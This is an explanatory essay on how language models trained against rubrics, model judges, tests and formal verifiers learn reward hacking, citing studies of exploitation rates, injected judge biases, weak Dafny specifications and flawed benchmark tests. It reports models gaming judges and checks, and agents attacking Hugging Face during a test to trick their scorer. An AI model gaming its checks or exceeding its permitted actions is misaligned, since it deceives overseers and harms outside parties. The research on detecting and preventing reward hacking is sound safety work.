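Some specifications, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, set out general principles for a model's behavior about being helpful, being honest and avoiding harm. These principles apply to requests that nobody foresaw, so developers don't need a new rubric for each prompt. But two principles that each make sense alone can require different answers to the same request.

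*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) searched for such conflicts automatically. The researchers generated requests that force a choice between two legitimate values. For example, advice on charging different prices in richer and poorer regions can set profits against fairness. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests, and their answers diverged significantly on more than 70,000 of them.

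Some divergence is unsurprising, because the four companies want different things from their models. The results for OpenAI's models are more informative, because one published specification applies to all of them. Cases in which every OpenAI model tested violated that specification were 5 to 13 times as common among requests that produced strong disagreement as among other requests. Three model judges also agreed only moderately on whether an answer complied, so careful readers can reach different verdicts from the same text, even before anyone trains a model on it.

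A weighted rubric adds up the weights of the criteria each answer meets, so an answer that meets two criteria with a weight of 3 can beat one that meets a single criterion with a weight of 5. A judge may also override a criterion that is marked as essential. In one *RubricBench* case, the human-written rubric required a complete piece of replacement code. The judge noted that one answer didn't provide it, then chose that answer anyway because it explained the problem better.

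## What happens when a model is trained against a rubric and its judge

When a judge overrides a criterion, it gives an answer an undeserved score, and training on that score makes the model more likely to write answers that benefit from the same mistake. A model can also gain undeserved points when the judge applies the rubric correctly, because the rubric may leave something out. Using a stricter judge reduces the mistakes but doesn't add what the rubric is missing.

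### Choosing answers by an imperfect score

Suppose a model writes N answers to a prompt and a developer keeps the one with the highest score. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, work out how good that answer will be on average. Let P be an answer's score and G its true quality, both measured in standard deviations above or below the average answer. They assume that P and G are jointly normal with correlation ρ. Roughly, this means that both follow bell curves and that answers scoring one standard deviation higher are on average ρ standard deviations better. Then

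expected true quality of the chosen answer = ρ × M(N)

Here M(N) is the expected maximum of N independent draws from a standard normal distribution. M(N) is about 1.54 for N = 10 and 2.51 for N = 100.

The proof splits quality, G, into a part that the score, P, reflects and a part that it doesn't: G = ρP + √(1 − ρ²) × Z. Z is independent of P, so choosing the highest P leaves the average of Z at zero, and only ρP contributes to average quality.

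When a judge picks the highest-scoring of 100 answers, its choice is on average 2.26 standard deviations better than a typical answer if ρ = 0.9, but only 1.25 better if ρ = 0.5. The chosen answer's score averages 2.51 standard deviations above the mean in both cases, so a developer who sees only the scores can't tell which judge is worse. A judge with ρ = 0.5 needs nearly 600 answers to match what a perfect judge gets from 10.

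Under this formula, a poor judge slows progress but never reverses it, because ρ × M(N) keeps growing with N as long as ρ is above zero. Training can turn out worse than this, because the formula assumes that score and quality are related in the same way among the highest-scoring answers as among the rest. If the top scores go mostly to answers that fool the judge, selecting more aggressively lowers quality. Training also changes the model that writes the answers. The original model could easily have written the best of 100 answers, but after hundreds of updates the model may write kinds of answers that almost never appeared when ρ was measured.

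Reddy and Karmakar produced a reversal like this with very short computer programs. Their judge predicted a program's quality from surface features without running it. As N grew, the true quality of the programs it chose, on a scale from 0 to 1, peaked near N = 512 and fell to 0.10 at N = 2,048. When they chose programs by running them, quality reached 0.83. In a much larger space of programs, the quality of the judge's choices leveled off instead of falling.

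The formula is also only a rough guide to real judges. Some language models' judgments of code had a correlation of about 0.12 with the true results. Yet with 32 candidates, these models achieved 74% of what a perfect check would have, because they ranked the top candidates well.

According to *RubricArmor*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in 2023 that training against a learned preference reward model beyond a certain point lowers the score from a "gold" reward model, which stands in for the true objective. Open-ended medical advice has no gold standard, so studies of rubrics usually compare the training judge with a stronger one.

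### False credit from the judge

Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI, a data company, made the most detailed of these comparisons. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical prompts, and separately on about 19,800 science prompts, with a rubric for each prompt. For each set of prompts, they trained once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, and kept everything else the same. Developers often use weak judges because strong ones cost much more to run.

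A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same answers against the same rubrics but never supplied the reward. Every 25 training steps, the model answered 300 test prompts in its subject, and the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge credited now but had not credited at the previous check. Their measure is

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects ÷ weight of all newly credited criteria

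Suppose the judge newly credits three criteria with weights 5, 3 and 2. If all three panel members reject the one with weight 3, the exploitation rate is 3/10, or 30%. If one member accepts it, the rate is zero, because the measure counts only criteria that the whole panel rejects.

| Training judge | Exploitation rate, medicine | Exploitation rate, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
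| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, the panel rejected about two thirds of the new credit. The judge's scores kept rising while the panel's leveled off. For larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the exploitation rate in medicine also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

Training with the weak judge still improved the model overall. Its HealthBench score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of the gain. With the strong judge, the score reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316. A developer who had stopped the weak run at step 200 would have kept most of the benefit, but the training judge's scores did not indicate when to stop.

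Mahmoud and colleagues used a language model to sort all 53,447 false credits by cause. In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the judge gave credit when the answer met only some of them. In 35%, the judge credited something that the answer only implied, or a claim without the required support. In 29%, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. The strong judge gave about a seventh as many false credits, but in nearly the same proportions.

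These errors weaken the claim that a single criterion is easier to check than a whole answer. A criterion that requires a diagnosis, a reason and an exception involves three checks. Splitting it into three criteria might help with the first kind of error, but it wouldn't stop a judge from crediting an answer with claims it doesn't state.

#### How much the panel's verdicts establish

The panel is made of model judges too, so Mahmoud and colleagues compared it with medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts in each subject. On macro-F1, a measure of agreement that gives equal weight to "met" and "not met", the panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 out of 100. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the experts about as well, scoring 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science. Some of the panel's rejections of 15–21% of GPT-OSS-120B's new credits may therefore be mistakes by the panel.

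GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 and 74.5, only about four to six points below the strong judge, yet it was exploited far more often by the end of training. The expert verdicts covered answers from GPT-4 models that had not been trained against either judge. A judge can be nearly as accurate as another on ordinary answers and still be much easier to exploit.

### Faults the rubric doesn't mention

Mahmoud and colleagues tested the rubrics themselves by comparing answers from the medical model trained with the strong judge against the original model's answers on 500 prompts. The three panel models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they judged with the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when they judged without it.

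The judges without the rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The trained model's answers were more comprehensive, but they were nearly three times as long and contained more false claims. A plausible explanation is that the rubrics mostly rewarded including things. Criteria for including something, such as a fact, a list or a disclaimer, held 90.2% of the weight, while criteria for avoiding something, such as false statements or invented details, held 8.6%. Over training, the share of inclusion criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria they met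 fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%.

For example, the trained model met 60.4% of the criteria that asked for a safety disclaimer, up from 25.6%, yet the judges without the rubric rated its answers slightly less safe. A model can earn these points by adding a sentence about seeing a doctor, even if the rest of its advice is unsound.

Mahmoud and colleagues think the imbalance arises because it is easier to list what a good answer contains than every way an answer can mislead. Some of the rubrics did have a catch-all criterion like "contains no medically incorrect statements". But to apply it, the judge has to know which statements are incorrect, and that is almost as broad a question as whether the answer is good.

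In another test, the original medical model received the rubric before it answered. The panel gave it 0.75, compared with 0.25 without the rubric. Training with the weak judge never raised the score without the rubric above 0.38. So the model could already produce most of what the rubrics required, and much of the gain from training may have come from learning what medical rubrics tend to require rather than from learning medicine.

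#### Doubts about the reversal

The instructions for the judges without the rubric biased them against the trained model's style. The prompt told them to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. That is reasonable for medicine, but judges without these instructions might have penalized length less. No doctors compared the two models' answers, and the judges with and without the rubric could make the same mistakes.

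The reversal was also much weaker on HealthBench prompts, where the same trained model's overall rating fell only from 4.64 to 4.41 and its factual correctness by 0.42 points. A likely reason is that the answers to these prompts grew less, to 1.7 times their original length. HealthBench's physician-written rubrics put more weight on avoiding faults, but they can't explain the smaller fall, because the model didn't train on them and the judges giving the ratings didn't see them.

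Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration once and describe the link between presence criteria and lower quality as a correlation. They haven't tested whether the decline would disappear if absence criteria carried more weight. But in all four main runs, judges that weren't given the rubric preferred the original model to the trained one. The stronger training judge reduced the damage, although it didn't make up for what the rubric left out. In medicine, overall quality fell by more than two points with the weak judge and by about one with the strong judge. In science, it fell by about 1.7 with the weak judge and 0.3 with the strong judge.

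### Which flaws a model learns to exploit

Real judges have many biases, which makes it hard to find out why a model exploits one and ignores another. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (June 2026) presents CHERRL, a testbed that avoids this problem by adding one known bias at a time. One judge scores each answer against the rubric. A second judge looks for a single irrelevant feature and adds 0.5 to the reward when it finds it. The feature might be certain words, a particular layout, a blessing, or praise for the answer within the answer. Because the researchers record the bonus separately, they can see when the model starts to exploit it.

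Qwen3-4B was trained with each of the four biases on two sets of prompts, one of them HealthBench. Six of the eight runs ended in reward hacking, with the reward rising while the ordinary rubric score stalled or fell. In the worst HealthBench run, the judge rewarded self-praise, and the model's score fell from 42.8 to 36.1. The same training without the bias raised it to 47.4.

Hacking began between step 68 and step 478, depending on the run. The model tended to find a biased feature sooner when good answers already contained it. Self-praise, which at first appeared more often in bad answers, took the longest to spread with both sets of prompts. This complicates oversight, because a reviewer will probably overlook a fault that tends to accompany good work. However, the biases were artificial, each run had only one, and the "clean" score came from another model judge.

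Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict which existing flaw in a judge a model would exploit first. Their judges compared answers to math problems with a reference answer instead of a rubric. Some of these judges accept certain worthless responses as correct. For each type of worthless response, the researchers calculated

exposure = how often the model writes it × how often the judge accepts it

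and multiplied the result by the 256 answers in each training step to get the expected number of undeserved rewards. Suppose a judge accepts one type 90% of the time, but the model writes it only once in 1,000 answers. It would earn about 0.2 rewards per step. A type that the judge accepts 60% of the time and the model writes in 2% of its answers would earn about 3, so the model should exploit it first even though the judge is better at rejecting it.

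Lyu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct against seven judges in 36 main runs, and the model exploited a flaw in 12 of those runs. The first flaw it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the highest acceptance rate in only six. In four runs, the researchers blocked one type of response by rule and recorded a new prediction, before training, of which flaw the model would exploit first. They were right in three.

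A more accurate judge wasn't always safer. One judge was a version of another that its developers had trained further to check answers, which raised its accuracy from 93.3% to 97.9%. On hard problems, the model exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs but the less accurate judge in only one. The extra training had made the judge better at grading normal answers but more likely to accept some worthless ones.

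All the exploitation happened on hard problems. GRPO rewards an answer for scoring above its batch's average, so when most honest attempts fail, a worthless response that the judge accepts gets a larger boost. On the hard problems, that boost was about 2.6 times what it would have been on the easy ones. Honest attempts could also rarely pass on superhuman tasks, at least early in training, which would make a flaw in the judge matter more.

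Two features of the experiment limit how far its results apply to other models. The base model wrote the worthless responses in only 19 of 174,760 answers, so Lyu and colleagues first trained it on examples that included them. Without those examples, it exploited no flaws in 300 training steps. The method also needs a list of flaws to test, and they took their 14 types from earlier research. A more capable model might fool the judge in ways nobody has listed.

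### Noticing the problem during training

The developer of the most capable model may have no stronger judge to compare with the training judge. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a check that uses only the model in training. The model writes answers with the rubric in view, and the researchers calculate how likely it is to write those same answers with and without the rubric. The gap between the two likelihoods shrinks as the model learns to meet the rubric's criteria without seeing them.

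With the weak judge, the gap stopped shrinking partway through training, within 100 steps of the point where the panel's scores peaked. A developer could have used this to decide when to stop training. But the check uses answers written to the rubric as its ideal, so it can't detect that the rubric is incomplete. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept closing until the end, yet judges without the rubric preferred the original model.

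In CHERRL, an AI agent read the training logs and compared early answers with late ones. It saw the prompts, rubrics, answers and total scores, but not the separate bonus. The best version of the agent located the start of hacking in all six runs, with an average error of 20 steps. Simpler monitors that examined each step by itself missed three of the six. Comparing answers over time works when the reader can recognize the change, such as increasing self-praise. Invented facts in a field the reader doesn't know would be harder to spot.

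Other methods change the reward. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random subset of the criteria at each training step, so that the model doesn't keep optimizing the same list. This may make it harder to exploit one criterion, but it can't add criteria that the rubric lacks. Reddy and Karmakar kept correcting a learned reward model with the results of running code. Without the corrections, the reward model's scores rose while the true results fell by 90%. Correcting a tenth of the answers kept the true results six times as high as with no corrections. That approach needs a steady supply of true results, which aren't available during training for a strategy memo or a new theory.

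Sometimes people notice the problem and fix it. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from Meta in which agents carry out tasks with simulated phone apps. A person writes a solution to each task, and the verifier compares it with every agent action that changes something. The verifier requires an exact match for details such as an email's recipient and uses a model judge for free text. On 450 attempts that people had labeled, it agreed with the labels 98% of the time, compared with 72% for a model judge alone.

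When Froger and colleagues used the verifier as a reward, an agent learned to exploit an initial version of it. On search tasks, only the agent's final message counts. The agent began to fill that message with material that overwhelmed the model judge, which then accepted wrong answers. The exact checks didn't help because the weakness was in the part that a program couldn't check. Adding a general test of the message's style stopped the exploit, and the researchers didn't need to understand the search tasks to see that something was wrong with the messages.

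The Gaia2 agent found the weakness by trial and error during training, but more capable agents can investigate a scorer deliberately. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. The evaluation group METR and Redwood Research investigated the incident, and METR concluded that the agents seemed driven mainly by learning how their scorer worked. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes the agents' coordinated efforts over several days to trick the scorer.

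## Tests and formal proofs: exact checking of a statement someone must write

A proof checker doesn't make the mistakes that models learn to exploit in judges. It gives no credit for a related idea or a vague mention, and it rejects an invalid proof however it is worded. If verifiers make oversight easier anywhere, it should be in programming and mathematics, where a program can determine whether work meets its specification, although people still have to get the specification right.

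### What a proof checker guarantees

Unlike unit tests, formal verification covers every possible input. The specification consists of a precondition, which states which inputs the program must handle, and a postcondition, which states what must be true of the output. A programmer or a language model writes a proof that the output meets the postcondition whenever the input meets the precondition.

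Most experiments with language models use Dafny, Verus or Lean. Dafny is a programming language built for verification, and an automatic solver does much of the proving. Verus does the same for programs in Rust, a language for operating systems and other low-level software. In Lean, more of the proof must be written out, but its verdicts are reliable as long as a small core program is correct. *AlgoVeri* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that solvers like Dafny's are large systems with a history of bugs. A proof can also contain a deliberate gap. In Lean, the keyword "sorry" stands in for a missing proof, and in Dafny, "assume false" makes it possible to prove anything. Developers can search for these keywords and reject any proof that contains them.

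Even a flawless checker leaves a gap between the formal statement and what its author meant, which Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, describe with two sets. Write I for all the pairs of inputs and outputs that the user would accept, and F for all the pairs that the formal specification accepts. A checked proof establishes that

(x, program(x)) is in F for every valid input x

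but the user wants the pair to be in I. If F contains pairs that are not in I, the specification is too weak, and a wrong program can pass. If I contains pairs that are not in F, it is too strong, and a correct program can fail. The checker works only with F, so it can't detect either problem.

### A sorting function that returns nothing

Suppose someone wants a function that sorts a list of whole numbers, and writes this postcondition:

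for all positions i < j in the output, output[i] ≤ output[j]

A program that returns an empty list for every input satisfies it. An empty list has no two positions to compare, so the condition holds trivially, and the checker is right to accept the proof. The author can add requirements one at a time, but most of them leave room for another wrong program. Take the input [2, 1, 1], which should become [1, 1, 2]:

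| Requirements so far | A wrong output that still passes |
|---|---|
| The output is in order | [ ] |
| It also has the same length as the input | [0, 0, 0] |
| Every number in it also occurs in the input | [1, 1, 1] |
| Every number in the input also occurs in it | [1, 2, 2] |
| Each number occurs as often as in the input | None |

The last requirement is that the output is a permutation of the input, and together with the first it determines the output completely. Because we already know what sorting is, we can see that the earlier versions are too weak.

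Preconditions can also be wrong. If the specification covers only lists that are already sorted, a program that returns its input unchanged satisfies even the full postcondition.

For some of their hardest specifications, Zhao and colleagues used Lean to prove that each clause can be satisfied and that dropping it would allow unwanted behavior. Without the permutation clause, for example, a sorting function could return any sorted list, whatever its input. These proofs show that each clause is needed, but they don't show that the specification is complete.

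### Verified programs that miss the intent

*A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) contains 12,504 formal specifications, collected partly by having language models translate existing ones between languages. Vericoding is their name for generating a program and its proof from a formal specification. Each model usually had five attempts at a task and saw the checker's error messages between attempts. Nine models together solved 82% of the Dafny tasks, 44% of the Verus tasks and 27% of the Lean tasks, counting a task as solved if at least one model succeeded.

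Bursuc and colleagues then read a random sample of the successful solutions. About 9% had specifications that were too weak, and another 15% had poor translations. So in roughly a quarter of the successes, the model had proved something other than what the original task required.

Zhao and colleagues give an example from this benchmark. The task is to find the length of the longest increasing subsequence of a list, meaning the longest rising sequence you can get by deleting numbers from the list. The Dafny specification requires only that the result lie between 0 and the length of the list, so a program that always returns 0 passes. The Lean version of the same task requires the right answer. Some of the gap between 82% and 27% may therefore come from easier specifications rather than an easier language.

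For the *AlgoVeri* benchmark, experts wrote matching specifications in all three languages for 77 textbook algorithms. A model judge then compared each verified program with a description of the algorithm in ordinary language.

| Model and language | Verified | Verified and accepted by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Dafny | 55.8% | 40.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Verus | 26.0% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Lean | 9.1% | 7.8% |
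| GPT-5.3 Codex, Dafny | 49.4% | 42.9% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, Verus | 14.3% | 11.7% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, Lean | 23.4% | 11.7% |

Gemini 3 Flash's drop in Dafny was 12 of the 77 problems, and GPT-5.3 Codex lost half of its verified Lean solutions. In some programs, the model cheated by leaving a deliberate gap in the proof. Others used a simpler algorithm than the description called for, for example by leaving out the step that makes a data structure fast. These simpler programs give correct outputs, and the specifications didn't mention speed.

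The judge may have made mistakes, and its strict instructions required it to reject a program that called a built-in sorting function, even though many users would be happy with that program. The drop therefore includes both real failures and departures from the exercise.

#### Training on weak specifications

A model can also learn to look for weak specifications. For his MIT thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with rewards from the Dafny verifier. The model's average reward on held-out tasks rose from 0.022 to 0.581. An average of 1 would mean that every program verified, and code that only compiled earned partial credit.

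Tan then read the model's answers to the five held-out prompts he had logged. In a task about packing cowbells, the postcondition required only a non-negative result, so the model returned 0. Another task was to compute the remaining area of a farm, and the model called a helper function in the specification that already computed it. This is reward hacking even though the verifier worked correctly, and a stricter verifier would have accepted the same programs.

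Five prompts are too few to tell how much of the gain was hacking. For the next run, Tan had Claude Opus 4.5 rate all 2,334 Dafny tasks in the vericoding benchmark and removed those that looked unfaithful, too revealing or too easy, which left about half. Training on these raised the held-out reward to a peak of 0.247, but it fell back to 0.097 by the end. The filter probably made the reward more meaningful, but it relied on a language model's ratings of which specifications were faithful.

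### Measuring how well models write specifications

Agarwal and colleagues tested specification writing by itself. They took 581 problems from Codeforces, a site for programming competitions, and asked models to write a precondition and a postcondition for each in Verus. They ran each specification on examples whose correct verdict they knew. On average, each problem had 80 valid inputs, 21 invalid inputs, 78 correct outputs and 55 wrong outputs. A specification had to give the right verdict on all of them.

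Many of the examples came from "hacks", inputs that competitors devise to break one another's programs. A successful hack makes a real program produce a wrong output, usually in a case the programmer overlooked. This makes hacks good at exposing weak specifications.

| Model | Accepts all valid inputs and correct outputs | Also rejects all invalid inputs and wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.4% | 77.8% |
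| GPT-5.3 Codex | 76.6% | 57.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.7% | 51.1% |

Three open models scored between 21.5% and 25.5% on the full test. GPT-5.3 Codex's score fell the most when wrong examples counted, because its specifications were often too weak. Some specifications in the study accepted a rectangle that wasn't the best, even though the problem required the best one.

GPT-5.3 Codex often understood the problems for which it wrote wrong specifications. Agarwal and colleagues looked at 187 such problems, each with a single correct output for every input, and the model wrote a correct Python program for 153 of them. Asking it to review its own specifications helped only partly, since it approved 49 of 191 faulty ones.

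Some failures come from the language rather than the task, since the open models often wrote specifications that didn't compile. Each model was also limited to $2.50 and 75 minutes per problem. But using competition problems made the test easier, because they state their requirements much more precisely than most requests for software do. The evaluation also relied on many correct and incorrect answers from people who had already solved the problems, and no such collection would exist for a superhuman task.

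#### Proving against specifying

*Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (Qian, Dong and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that allows the two skills to be compared on the same problems. It has 400 tasks, 100 each in C, Java, Rust and Python. A model reads a request in ordinary language, writes a formal specification, and then has to write a program that verifies against it. Qian and colleagues also wrote a hidden list of everything each specification should contain, and an automatic logic test compares the model's specification with that list. The model's guarantees must imply the ones on the list, and its precondition must allow every input the list allows, so a model can't pass by specifying a sorting program that accepts only input that is already sorted.

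These are averages over four models, each with one attempt and no repairs:

| Language | Program verifies, expert specification | Program verifies, model's own specification | Program verifies and the model's specification is complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 78% | 56% | 17% |
| Java | 95% | 82% | 47% |
| Rust | 83% | 72% | 49% |
| Python | 92% | 75% | 63% |
| All | 87% | 71% | 44% |

With an expert's specification, the models proved their programs correct 87% of the time. When the models wrote the specifications themselves, 71% of the programs passed the checker, but only 44% passed with a specification that covered the whole request. Someone relying on the checker alone would have accepted 27 of every 100 programs despite their incomplete specifications. Results were worst for C, perhaps because a C specification must also state which parts of memory a program may change, and a request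 in ordinary language may not mention that.

Better proving doesn't close this gap. When DeepSeek V3.2 could use the verifier's error messages to repair its C programs, the number that passed verification rose from 34 to 60, but the number that also had a complete specification rose only from 8 to 11.

A fuller specification can be harder to prove. Qian and colleagues had models list the requirements before formalizing them, which raised the average share of requirements covered from 72% to 78%. But with Kimi K2.7 Code on the Rust tasks, the number of verified programs fell from 91 to 60, and the number that also had a complete specification fell from 57 to 43. A developer who rewards only verified programs therefore gives a model that writes its own specifications a reason to leave requirements out.

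The logic test may undercount good specifications, because specifications it can't parse get no credit. Writing the specification isn't always the harder part. GPT-5.3 Codex wrote correct Verus specifications for 57.8% of the competition problems but produced verified Verus programs for only 14.3% of the textbook algorithms in *AlgoVeri*. The problems differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but proofs about complicated algorithms were still hard for models in early 2026. Models have quickly become better at proving. Bursuc and colleagues report that the best success rate at verifying existing Dafny programs rose from 68% for one model in June 2024 to 96% for several models combined about a year later.

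### Test suites

Most software has no formal specification, and its developers rely on tests. A test suite is too weak if it misses a case where the program fails, and too strong if it checks a detail that wasn't in the request, such as the exact wording of an error message.

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 repair tasks from real software projects, and human reviewers screened the tasks before its release. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 tasks that models often failed. Epoch AI (2026), in *SWE-bench Verified*, reports that at least 59.4% of them had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 tasks, or at least 16% of the benchmark. In another 2026 audit, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind, were broken.

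Because OpenAI chose tasks that models often failed, the 59.4% doesn't apply to the rest of SWE-bench Verified. That choice also made the audit unlikely to find tests that are too weak, since models tend to pass those. Using the flawed tests as a reward would penalize correct repairs, and a model could earn the reward only by guessing details that the request left out. Many developers had used this benchmark to compare their models, so tests that few people have examined may well be worse.

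### Mathematical proofs that models write

Until a proof is written in a formal language, somebody has to read it to check it. In February 2026, OpenAI ran an internal model on ten research-level problems from a challenge called First Proof. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that correctness on such problems is hard to establish without expert review.

By August, a model could do much of the formal work too. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents solutions to ten open problems, all found by an internal version of its model Astra. People prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then wrote a Lean proof of each result. Quartz (2026) reports that the manuscript ran to 249 pages and that the Lean files contained no "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. OpenAI said that finding the solutions cost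 roughly $2,000 in total.

In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model under the title *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many came with Lean proofs. *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (The Next Web, 2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the results without formal proofs could contain errors. To check those results, a mathematician still has to follow the whole argument.

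A mathematician reviewing a manuscript with a Lean proof can skip the argument but must still check that the formal theorem, including every definition it uses, matches the manuscript's claim. Suppose a theorem begins "every regular graph", but a mistake in the formal definition means that no graph counts as regular. The theorem is then trivially true, and Lean will accept a one-line proof of it. Someone must also judge whether the result is new and important, which no proof checker does.

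Comparing statements can take expertise. Tan cites the Liquid Tensor Experiment, a project to formalize a result by the mathematician Peter Scholze, in which experts needed a month just to state one key theorem in Lean. Reading a finished statement should take less time than writing it, and many theorems use definitions already in Lean's library. But if a model writes new definitions along with the theorem, a reviewer has to check those too.

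### Short statements and long proofs

An exact checker helps most when the statement is short and the proof is long. Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's proof takes more than a hundred pages, and few people can follow it. If a model wrote a formal proof a thousand times as long, using concepts nobody had seen before, a reviewer would need to check only the one-line statement and the definitions of whole numbers, addition and powers. This is the strongest support for the claim that an exact checker lets people supervise work they couldn't judge themselves.

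Programs can have the same advantage, since the two requirements for sorting apply equally to a ten-line program and to ten thousand lines of optimized machine code. A longer example from *AlgoVeri* is maximum flow, the problem of sending as much as possible through a network of pipes. Under its specification, no pipe may exceed its capacity, whatever flows into a junction must flow out again, and no other valid flow may carry more. The definitions take about a page, but a reader can check them without knowing how to find the best flow. The proof is usually the longest part, and Tan notes that published verification projects often contain three to ten lines of proof for every line of code.

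Zhao and colleagues conclude that people should shift from checking the details of programs to checking whether their specifications are valid and complete. This saves work only if the goal is easier to state than the method. In Tan's farm example, the specification already contained the formula for the area, so whoever wrote it had solved the problem before the model started.

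## Whether checking is easier than producing on superhuman tasks

A proof checker can verify a thousand-page formal proof of a one-line theorem, but most superhuman work won't take that form. Supervisors will have to judge designs, plans and arguments they couldn't have come up with. Leike and colleagues assumed in 2018 that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it. Rubrics and test suites rely on much the same assumption.

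"Easier" can refer to effort, expertise or computation. A Sudoku, an example in Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, takes a lot of effort to solve and very little to check, but most people who can check one could also solve it eventually. With a website, the difference is mainly in expertise. Wei notes that a team of engineers needs many years to write the code for a site like Instagram, while other people can quickly see whether it works. Computation is the number of steps a computer needs. Finding a round trip through every town on a map can take an enormous number of steps, while checking one takes few.

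Someone who can't program can check whether a website's photos load but not whether it stores passwords safely, so checking takes less expertise than producing for only part of what matters. Even where checking is easier, it may still take too long. If a reactor design took 10,000 years of expert work to produce and 100 years to check, checking would be a hundred times easier but still far too slow to provide a reward.

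The older plans and the newer verifiers therefore need a stronger premise. A checker with less time, knowledge and computing power than the producer must be able to reject nearly all bad outputs, including those that look good, and still accept enough good ones for the producer to learn from.

### Learning to check without learning to solve

Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP, the class of problems whose solutions can be checked quickly, cannot be solved quickly, although nobody has proved it. This supports the idea that checking is easier than producing for some problems when the checker is exact. Model judges and reward models, however, have to learn to check. If a model could learn this only by learning to produce good answers, a verifier would always need to be as capable as the model it supervises.

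Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, proved that one type of reward model doesn't have this problem. An implicit reward model is a language model whose own probabilities serve as scores:

reward = β × ln(probability of the answer after training ÷ its probability before training)

Here β is a fixed positive number. Razin and colleagues showed that the model can learn to check answers to a task without learning to solve it, even though raising an answer's reward also makes the model more likely to write that answer. The model can score every correct answer at least δ above every wrong one while its chance of writing a correct answer grows by a factor of at most e^(δ/β). With δ = 1 and β = 0.2, the factor is about 148, so a model that began with one chance in a trillion of writing a correct answer could become a perfect checker and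 still have only about one chance in seven billion.

One test of whether checking is easier than producing used round trips through a network. Pythia-1B, a small language model, learned from pairs of proposed routes, only one of which was a valid round trip. On new networks, it ranked the valid route higher 99.3% of the time. But it could not write any valid routes itself, even for the networks it had trained on.

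This shows that a model can learn to check solutions without being able to produce them, but labels for this task were easy to get. A program can label any number of routes as valid or invalid, which isn't possible for a superhuman task without an exact check. The model also compared two routes at a time, so it would have been right half the time by guessing. In other experiments, Razin and colleagues found that implicit reward models often did worse than ordinary ones on answers that had the same meaning in different words. A verifier that has learned superficial features of good answers can look accurate until the wording changes.

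### Wentworth's objection and Christiano's reply

The alignment researcher John Wentworth argues in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that people think checking is easier than producing because they generalize from a biased sample. NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so it can't be used to estimate how often checking is easy. His counterexample is that anybody can write a program that eventually stops, but no method can determine for every program whether it stops.

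Paul Christiano, who helped develop both amplification and debate, replied that a supervisor doesn't have to accept every possible program. If someone asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and gets one that is 6.0000001 inches tall, they can ask for a taller pile. In the same way, a supervisor can send back a program unless it obviously stops.

A supervisor can often make checking easier by changing what the producer has to submit, such as by requiring evidence along with the answer. Another commenter gives the example of semiprimes, which are products of two primes. Making a large semiprime is easy, but checking that a number is one generally requires factoring it, which can be very hard. If the producer must also submit the two primes, the checker only has to multiply them and test that each is prime.

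Wentworth answered that a producer may be looking for outputs that fool the checker, so the checker has to handle the hardest cases rather than typical ones. In his view, reviewing a scientific paper is easier than writing one only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every problem. He also thinks writing secure software is easier than verifying that software is secure.

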